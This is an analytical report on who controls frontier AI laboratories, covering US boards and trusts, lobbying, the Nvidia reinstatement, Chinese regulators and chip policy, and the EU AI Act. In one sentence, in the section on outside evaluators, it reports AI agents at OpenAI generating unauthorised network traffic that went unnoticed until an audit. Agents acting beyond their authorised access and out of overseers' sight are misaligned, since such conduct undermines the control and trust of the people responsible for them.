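American companies still decide which frontier models to train and, most of the time, when to release them. The chief executive usually makes the final decision, though at some companies directors, trustees or founders can overrule it. Governments have seldom interfered with who holds this power. Two state attorneys general did so at OpenAI in 2025, and in November 2026 President Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate the chief executive they had just dismissed. Companies also influence governments, partly by lobbying and partly because governments need what the companies produce.

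### Who can overrule a chief executive?

A legal right to dismiss someone can be hard to use. In November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's profit-making subsidiary fired Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

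In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of Delaware and California to accept the change. They did so on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company and appoints its directors.
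- When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

Few American officials have obtained such strong terms on model releases. These two used old charity law rather than a new AI statute, and no president can revoke the terms by executive order. But nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so to overrule the company, the Foundation's directors would mostly have to reverse their own decisions.

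Anthropic divides power among more people. Its seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dario Amodei therefore needs three of the other six to agree with him. A Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the four directors elected by the trust could in principle remove Amodei, unless the company's rules require a larger majority.

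Others may be able to overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers. Lawyers who worked on the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the required majority would grow over time. Critics pointed out in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, insiders now have much of the power that critics thought outside investors had.

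Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think guardians like these can harm the mission they protect. Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and accepted an independent board that could override Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021, the board refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions in market value, overrode the board and gave the licensee permanent rights. According to Gioino, Fried sees the same pattern in OpenAI's failed attempt to remove Altman and thinks the new Foundation is no better restrained.

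He preferred Anthropic's June design, when investors could still abolish the trust, because the trustees would back down rather than provoke them. But the main reason to have a trust is presumably to stop a profitable model that the trustees think is dangerous, and a trust that backs down whenever investors object strongly could not do that. With only three companies to compare, there is little evidence for either view.

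Meta, Google and xAI have no comparable guardian.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Body meant to protect a mission | Stock market listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation | The Foundation | 2027 at the earliest |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four; the founders' share decides the other three | Long-Term Benefit Trust | November 2026 |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of the votes in the parent company, Alphabet | None | 2004 |
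| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60 per cent of the votes | None | 2012 |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX, which owns it | None | June 2026, as part of SpaceX |

In practice, nobody can remove Zuckerberg without his consent. For years, Meta resisted shareholders' attempts to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Google is more conventional. Demis Hassabis runs its AI laboratory but reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who can overrule him as he can any other manager.

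### What a stock market listing changes

A listing gives the public a financial stake in an AI company, but not necessarily much say in it. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote the founders on general matters. The company's structure also exempts it from Nasdaq's requirement for an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on its nominating committee.

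A listed company must disclose its finances, and Anthropic's spending commitments make it harder to decide to slow down. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it can afford a delay of a few months, but a pause of several years would be harder to afford.

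Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not bend "to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had read Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced 11 days after the listing suggests it will go a little further than that. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that the founders may make decisions that lower the share price, so shareholders would find it harder to claim that the company had misled them if it delayed training.

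OpenAI will face these pressures later. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Altman called September an "ill-advised moment to go public".

### Lobbying and dependence

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, nearly 60 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the government watchdog POGO, puts their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. These sums exclude campaign donations and are tiny for companies of this size. The quarter's $7.5 million is less than 0.05 per cent of Anthropic's revenue alone. Anthropic has asked Congress for binding rules, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side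 of no regulation".

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business would have a privileged position even if it never lobbied. In a market economy, companies decide whether to invest and hire. Officials can forbid companies to do things but cannot easily order them to invest, so officials have to offer inducements. If a new rule makes investment less profitable, companies invest less, people lose jobs and voters blame the government. If politicians foresee this, they drop the rule without any company having to threaten them. Political scientists call this kind of influence structural power.

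AI companies keep more power than most companies because governments need their expertise and tools. The NSA, for example, used Anthropic's Mythos during the Pentagon's ban on the company.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study mainly of company takeover rules, another political scientist, Pepper Culpepper, argues that companies usually win on technical questions that voters ignore, because politicians defer to their expertise. When an issue becomes prominent, politicians can gain votes by opposing business, and companies lose more often.

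Nvidia's sales to China allow a rough test of both arguments. In April 2025, the administration reportedly dropped a plan to restrict the company's H20 chip after Jensen Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club and Nvidia promised investment in American data centres. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* relays this account from NPR. Lindblom would have predicted that decision, but the administration halted the sales that same month.

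In the months before Trump reversed his position on chip sales in July, Huang travelled with him and courted allies in the White House, according to The Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. The promise of investment was therefore not enough on its own, and Huang's personal access to Trump seems to have mattered more.

Nvidia suffered a later setback on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later, the department put Megaspeed, the Singapore customer suspected of supplying China, on a list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Nvidia had been more successful when the matter drew little public attention. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated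 Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

The new rule came 18 days after the Times reported Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. That timing fits Culpepper's argument, although officials may have begun drafting the rule earlier.

### The president and Nvidia's board

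Nvidia's directors accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November. Six days later, their chairman, Harvey Jones, said they did not intend to bring him back. On 20 November, Trump argued for Huang's return at a press conference, then sent senior officials to persuade the board over the weekend, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026). The directors voted unanimously on 22 November to reinstate him, according to a company filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

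Trump openly took credit. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said, according to an Associated Press report that WHDH published as *Trump says ‘I believe my intervention was very important’*. He told CNBC that he had spoken to the directors and "convinced them", according to TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return*. Semafor reported that he had dialled into a board meeting, but he declined to confirm this. Nvidia said only that senior officials had given the board their input.

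No law let Trump choose Nvidia's chief executive. But the directors wanted to know whether Huang's return would endanger national security, and they needed the government to tell them. The administration that answered wanted Huang back, licensed Nvidia's exports and was conducting a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, so officials hardly needed to threaten anyone. Trump also issued no order, so a court had nothing obvious to review.

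The directors also had commercial reasons to reverse their decision. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Huang resigned, and employees and investors signed a petition for his return. The shares rose 33 per cent when trading opened after the announcement. Trump justified the reinstatement partly by its expected benefit to the American economy, which is close to Lindblom's explanation of why politicians look after large companies. So he may have been serving Nvidia's shareholders as much as commanding its board.

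The board added some checks of its own. It formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security risks, and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

### Checks from employees and outside evaluators

Employees can restrain a chief executive by threatening to leave, because a laboratory is worth much less without its researchers. OpenAI's staff used that power in 2023 against the directors who were worried about safety, so staff pressure does not always lead to more caution. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger stayed, but estimated a greater than ten per cent risk that AI kills everyone within a decade, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

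Employees have also appealed collectively in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. No company has to obey such a letter, though managers may find many signatures harder to dismiss than one resignation. Stock market listings could discourage employees from supporting a model's delay, since those who still hold shares may lose money if it happens. But listings could also let employees sell some of their shares, making it easier for them to afford to quit.

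Amodei and Altman both promised in September to embed outside evaluators in their companies. At OpenAI, engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. An outsider looking for problems might have understood it sooner, but full access was not enough for the engineers to do so.

Embedded evaluators could still only warn or publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues want them to be neither paid nor controlled by the company. An evaluator who depends on the company for access may hesitate to publish findings that would end the arrangement.

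Companies could slow down together, but an agreement between competitors to delay their products may break antitrust law. If three laboratories agreed to postpone training until they had better safety tests, they would also be protecting each other from competition. In 2026, senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An exemption that covered only test results and incident reports would carry little risk of abuse, but it would not allow the joint delay that Amodei and others say they need. An exemption broad enough for that would require someone outside the industry to check that the delay was about safety.

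### Could private bodies certify developers?

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a compromise between company discretion and a government regulator. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and a developer could choose to have one of them certify that it met a high standard of care. Certification would protect the developer from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of a model. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but generally not the developer.

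Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Developers already change their models almost weekly, so he would have certifiers examine a company's practices as a whole rather than approve each model. Certifiers could try different methods and compete with one another. They could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might face antitrust problems if they exchanged it directly.

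The main objection is that private parties would decide how much danger the public must accept, and some victims would lose the right to sue. If developers choose their certifier, a lenient one will attract customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the banks' own securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, but officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a lenient certifier. Supervising a handful of certifiers should take fewer experts than testing every model.

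Because the scheme is voluntary, a reckless developer could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits. The scheme's influence depends on the courts. If judges rarely hold developers liable for what customers do, the protection is worth little and few companies will join. If large damages are likely, losing a certificate could be expensive enough to make a company delay a release, even though the certifier could not forbid it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among banks, which legislators only later made binding.

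## Who directs AI laboratories in China?

Chinese AI companies choose most of what they train, but they need official approval for much else. Officials decide whether a company may offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, how many American chips it may import and, since 2026, whether some of its researchers may go abroad. China is a party-state, meaning that Communist Party bodies sit above and inside the government, and no court or parliament can overrule the party's leaders. But those leaders cannot review every model and chip order themselves, and the agencies that act for them have different goals.

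### Which bodies hold power

Party commissions bring senior officials together to set priorities. Xi Jinping chairs the commission for cyberspace. Its permanent office is also a government agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), so its officials can act for either the party or the state.

| Body | Main power over frontier AI | Decision points |
|---|---|---|
| CAC, under the party's cyberspace commission | Registers public AI services; polices content and data | Release, use |
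| Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body created in 2023 | Sets research priorities | Inputs, training (indirectly) |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry | Approves Nvidia purchases; hosts the office that reviews foreign investment | Inputs |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Runs industrial policy and telecoms licensing | Inputs, release |
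| Ministry of Commerce | Controls exports of Chinese technology | Access |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Buy surveillance systems; guard against leaks and spies | Use |
| Central Military Commission | Commands the armed forces and their purchasing | Use |
| Provincial and city governments | Review models first; supply subsidies, computing power and investment | Inputs, release |

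As far as outsiders know, none of these bodies licenses individual training runs. They influence training mainly through chips, staff and money. Local governments often counter the regulators' influence, because a city gains jobs, tax revenue and prestige from hosting a successful laboratory.

### How a company releases a public model

Companies have had to register generative AI services for the Chinese public since August 2023, almost three years before Trump signed his voluntary framework. A technical standard of February 2024, known as TC260-003, set out what they should test. It later became the basis of a national standard. The main steps are:

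1. The company checks its training data. Reviewers read at least 4,000 samples, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion of state power to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The model must answer at least 90 per cent of a sample of them acceptably.
3. It tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of a separate set it ought to answer. That second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by blocking politics altogether.
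4. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, whose officials can test the model themselves before they pass the file to Beijing.
5. The national office registers the service. The company also files a description of its algorithm.

A company that builds an app on another developer's registered model can usually follow a simpler local procedure. After launch, providers have to deal with illegal output, and since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content.

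Officials call this process a filing, but it works much like a licence, because a company that launched a chatbot without it would risk losing the service. Many companies complete the process, and the CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

The tests mostly cover what a chatbot tells its users. They are far more likely to catch a model that insults the party than one that can hack into a bank. American officials cited the latter kind of danger when they restricted Anthropic's Fable. Many Chinese laboratories also publish their model weights, and it is unclear how far rules written for services offered to the public apply to a company that only posts files for others to download.

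### Command or bargaining?

On one reading of Chinese politics, the party can command any firm. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a company that objects has no independent court to turn to. In November 2020, a month after Jack Ma criticised regulators in public, they halted the listing of his payments company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. Five months later, regulators fined his other company, Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power, and few founders have challenged the party so openly since.

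Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, two American political scientists, described a very different system in *Policy Making in China* (1988). They studied energy projects, including the Three Gorges Dam, and found that authority below the top leaders was split among many agencies. A ministry and a province hold the same rank, so neither can give the other orders. Officials who wanted the dam had to bargain with a province that would lose land to the reservoir, and unresolved disputes went up to leaders who had little time for them. Scholars call this fragmented authoritarianism. The AI equivalent would be bargaining among a CAC official who fears blame for what a chatbot says, an industry official who wants better models quickly, and a planner who wants customers for Huawei's chips.

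*High Wire* (2024), by the law professor Angela Zhang, also covers the role of companies and how regulation changes over time. In her account, agencies regulate an industry lightly while the top leaders favour its growth, and companies use that time to lobby and expand. Problems build up until the leaders signal alarm. Agencies then compete to look tough, because none wants to seem slow, and they regulate too harshly. When the damage to the economy becomes obvious, the leaders rein them in. The campaign against technology companies after 2020 roughly followed this course. Zhang thinks AI regulation has so far been lenient, partly because the state also invests in AI companies and buys from them.

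A single case can help distinguish the two readings. If the party simply commands, a decision should match the leaders' wishes from the start and change little when companies complain. If agencies bargain, they should want different things, successive drafts should get weaker, and the result should look like a compromise. The test is imperfect because leaders who want growth may soften a rule without any pressure.

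### From draft to final text

The CAC published draft rules on generative AI on its own in April 2023. It issued the final version in July with six other bodies, including the planning, industry and science ministries.

| | April 2023 draft | July 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of products for the public | Research and other work exempt if not offered to the public in mainland China |
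| Training data | Provider guarantees that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider takes effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Unacceptable output | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed period for retraining |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan where no other law applied | No separate fines; other laws still apply |

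The draft rules were close to impossible to meet. Nobody can guarantee that billions of web pages are true, and a model trained on them will sometimes be wrong. Companies and academics said so during the consultation, and the ministries responsible for growth then signed a looser text. This fits the bargaining view well. However, the final rules still require output to uphold "core socialist values", so the companies won concessions only on engineering.

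The softening of the rules lasted. Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to the public at the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect, and hundreds of services followed.

Officials were stricter about AI companions. In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules for human-like services, which imitate a person and form an emotional bond with the user. The draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours, have a human take over if a user threatened suicide, and get a guardian's consent before children used a companion for emotional support. Shortly before rules took effect on 15 July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents.

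This affected one type of product and left the underlying models alone, so it does not appear to be the start of one of Zhang's crackdowns. ByteDance and Alibaba could drop the agents and continue their frontier work. Regulators have so far found it easier to restrict how Chinese consumers use AI than to restrict its development.

### Who gets Nvidia's chips?

The Chinese state is more openly divided over chips. AI companies want Nvidia's chips because they are still the best for training. Chinese chipmakers want protection from Nvidia's competition, and security officials worry about relying on an American supplier. In July 2025, the CAC summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors. That September, the CAC told large companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese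 market.

Officials also encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The Financial Times' *DeepSeek's next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* (2025) reports that DeepSeek could not complete the training on them, so it returned to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The technical limits of Huawei's chips therefore restricted how far officials could steer the laboratory's choice of hardware.

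After Washington approved sales of the more powerful H200, China delayed them for months. In July 2026, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that each company had to explain how many it needed and why, and that the total might stay below 200,000. A single large data centre can hold twice that number of newer chips. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary training bottleneck without giving up its aim of self-sufficiency.

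Under the compromise that followed, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August, according to Goel in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. The United States had cleared such companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted most of those chips to stay outside the mainland, where they would not take sales from Chinese chipmakers. Companies could use some in Hong Kong, though it has little spare power or data centre space. The NDRC kept the final say. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, doubts that the shipments will help Nvidia much, because domestic chips have already taken over the market. By November, Nvidia had halted its H200 shipments, so the compromise may have brought in few chips beyond the first batches.

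This looks like bargaining, with a strong agency in the middle. The companies did not get what they asked for, but fast-growing demand for computing power helped change a policy that had kept Nvidia out. If the leaders had wanted self-sufficiency above all else, they could have kept the ban.

### The Manus acquisition

Manus is an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as booking a trip or sorting job applications. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022 and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion.

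By January, the NDRC, the commerce ministry and the antitrust regulator had begun examining Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus. In March, the authorities stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving China, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April, the foreign investment security review office, hosted by the NDRC, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to reverse it. Meta had already completed the deal and built Manus's technology into its own products. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus annonce reprendre ses activités de manière indépendante*, an AFP report, calls the reversal unprecedented for a completed deal in the AI sector and notes that the NDRC gave no further public explanation.

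A person briefed on the NDRC's thinking told the Financial Times that a finished deal was hard to undo, so the order was more of a warning to others and a bargaining chip before Xi's summit with Trump. But both companies obeyed it. Tencent, ZhenFund and Sequoia China, all earlier investors in Manus, bought the company back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026), and it resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September.

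The Manus case is the best recent evidence for the command reading. Three agencies looked at the deal, but none is known to have protected it, and neither Meta nor Manus's move to Singapore could save it. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* says regulators based their authority on where Manus had developed its technology, not where it was registered. Their power to keep the founders in China probably mattered at least as much, since a state can do little to a company's servers abroad.

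The state blocked Manus's sale to Meta but didn't take over the laboratory. Manus continued to serve foreign users and launched a new version for them in late September. The state-run Global Times reports in *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* that the company was also hiring a team to make products for China, a market it had left. The founders may have decided to return for commercial reasons or to regain official favour.

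### Keeping researchers at home

Travel limits on AI researchers began informally. In March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key research staff. NDTV, which relayed the story, added that the government reportedly had a say over who could invest in DeepSeek. According to The Decoder, nobody had confirmed whether the company or the state had ordered the travel limits. By then, officials had started warning prominent AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States.

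In May 2026, sources told Bloomberg that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad. According to the report, carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials chose people for their importance to the country, and not only for their rank or employer. China had long applied such controls to nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies, but rarely to employees of private ones.

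By September, some spouses and children of top AI staff also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Taiwanese outlet Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* (2026) describes these State Council rules as the legal basis for tighter control of AI staff. But the agencies had been restricting researchers for months before the rules existed.

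Officials have tightened these limits at every step. They retreated after issuing draft rules in 2023, but have so far shown no sign of doing so here. The limits could hurt companies more than a content filter would. An engineer who wants an international career may leave China before becoming important enough to need permission, and a laboratory in Hangzhou may struggle to persuade a Chinese researcher in California to return. In its export letter to Anthropic, the American government also treated researchers as a security risk, but it wanted to keep foreigners away from a model, while the Chinese government wants to stop its own experts from taking knowledge abroad.

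### What the regulator learned from a competitor

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a 154-page report accusing seven Chinese AI companies of misusing Claude. Anthropic said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude and trained their models on the answers. It reported more than 23 million exchanges from Moonshot between May and July and 12.1 million from DeepSeek over two weeks in July, according to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*. One set of requests came from engineers building a case-management system for a city police force. Another involved footage from cameras in Chengdu, some near military sites.

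Anthropic competes with both companies and wants tighter controls on China, so it had reasons to publish the allegations. Chinese officials nevertheless took them seriously. The CAC summoned all seven companies and then sent officials to the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot to question executives and staff, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) points out that Alibaba was not the focus, even though Anthropic had accused it of a larger campaign. That suggests the CAC cared much more about Chinese secrets reaching an American company than about anyone copying Claude. No outcome appears to be public.

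If Anthropic's account is right, the CAC, the regulator with the most power over Chinese chatbots, did not know which model was answering users' questions. Officials seem to have found out from a foreign company. The CAC's registration tests check a chatbot's answers, which look the same whichever model produces them. Aghion and Tirole's economic model also implies that a laboratory the CAC can overrule has good reason not to volunteer awkward information.

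### State money and party committees

The Chinese state also influences companies from inside, by investing in them through funds it owns. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that government funds invested about $184 billion in roughly 9,600 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. These funds tended to choose firms with weaker records than private investors did, and private investors often put money into the same firms afterwards. Local governments compete for promising companies. In March 2025, state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all invested in Zhipu, now called Z.ai. A laboratory can hardly ignore several local governments that own shares in it, but it can also ask each of them for help.

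Special management shares, often called golden shares, give the state influence for very little money. In 2021, a company owned by state bodies, including a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. A CAC-linked fund took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. These subsidiaries run media and internet services, so the stakes were presumably meant to give the state control over content. A director might also learn about AI plans early, but outsiders cannot tell whether directors have ever changed a decision about training a model.

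Party committees are more common and usually weaker. The party's charter calls for a branch wherever three or more party members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. At state-owned enterprises, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private firms, it has no general right to make decisions, but it can pass on official priorities and report on managers' actions. Founders who want chips, investment or permission to travel have good reason to take those priorities seriously.

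The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has so many ways to influence a laboratory that it seldom needs to seize one. China's leaders also want things that orders can't produce. The best Chinese laboratories depend on young engineers who could work elsewhere, and a company that answered first to a ministry would probably lose some of them. The article predicts that the state will build computing platforms, set standards and steer purchases, but leave the laboratories in private hands. Only something like a war over Taiwan, a serious AI accident, or a laboratory that was both indispensable and defiant would change that, and even then officials would try tighter licences and direct instructions before taking ownership.

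### What facial recognition firms gained from the police

The best statistical evidence on Chinese state demand concerns facial recognition, an earlier kind of AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest with nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. After local unrest, police bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras. To check that unrest caused these purchases, the researchers used local weather, which affects whether people protest but shouldn't otherwise affect what the police buy. They also found that weather favourable to protest produced less unrest where police had already bought more of this technology.

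The companies also benefited. In the two years after they won a contract, they produced about 49 per cent more software products than before, for both private customers and the government. A companion study, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), helps explain why by comparing contracts with police forces that had many surveillance cameras to contracts with forces that had few. Firms with access to more video later developed more commercial software, because they could apply what they learned from police data elsewhere.

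These studies show that a repressive state can encourage innovation by being a good customer, at least where it holds the scarce input. They are weaker evidence about today's language models, because police video was ideal for training face-recognition systems, while DeepSeek and Moonshot train mainly on text and code, and their scarcest input is computing power. Chinese police departments may still become important customers for these models, but they don't seem to have created the companies that lead the field.

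### Military–civil fusion

Since 2015, Xi has promoted military–civil fusion, a national strategy for sharing technology, staff and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces. American officials often cite it as a reason to treat any strong Chinese AI company as a military supplier. The strategy's aims support the view that the state commands the laboratories, but its results are more mixed, since defence bureaucracies everywhere tend to prefer suppliers they know.

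*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. State-owned defence companies and research institutes won the most, but many newer private firms and universities also won some. The market is therefore open to outsiders, though it mostly does not involve frontier laboratories.

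Sources disagree about how far Chinese AI laboratories work for the military. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved with the defence industry, and contrasts them with Anthropic, which placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. A laboratory's consent may matter less than either account suggests. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the Chinese military can download and adapt a model without a contract with the company. Unlike Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, a Chinese laboratory that had released its weights could withhold only its next model and its engineers' help.

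### What outsiders cannot see

Much of what is known about these cases comes from a few foreign news organisations and their unnamed sources. Chinese officials often give companies instructions orally, and the companies rarely talk about them. Outsiders cannot read party committee minutes or classified military contracts. Published records can also change. In November 2026, Bloomberg found documents filed with Beijing regulators that described Moonshot's contract to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputed their accuracy. After Bloomberg contacted the company, the documents no longer mentioned it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens*.

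This secrecy makes it difficult to compare the two readings fairly. Bargaining leaves some public traces, such as a weaker final draft or a partial lifting of a ban. An order that a laboratory obeys immediately may leave none, so the public record could make Chinese companies look more independent than they are. It could also hide successful resistance, because a founder who had talked an official out of a demand would be unwise to announce it. Outsiders would probably not have heard if DeepSeek had ever refused the Chinese military, whereas when Anthropic refused the Pentagon, both sides published their arguments and a judge examined the emails.

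## What can states without the leading laboratories control?

States without a leading AI laboratory can decide which models companies may sell on their territory and require foreign developers to answer questions as a condition of selling there. They can't make a developer supply a model, and the US government can stop an American developer from supplying one. The European Union, Britain and the Gulf monarchies all depend on American models and chips, but they have very different institutions.

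| | European Union | Britain | UAE and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides at home | The Commission, under laws that member governments and the Parliament agree | Ministers, as long as they control the House of Commons | Ruling families |
| What they can order | Information, tests, safety measures, withdrawal from the EU market | Little that is specific to frontier AI | State investment, land, electricity, purchases |
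| What Washington can switch off | Hosted American models; new American chips | The same | The same |
| Main leverage | A market of about 450 million people; Dutch chipmaking machines | Testers whose work the laboratories find useful | Capital and energy |

### How the EU's AI Act divides power

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for frontier AI are in a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is capable enough to belong to this stricter group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California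 and New York. The developer must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will.

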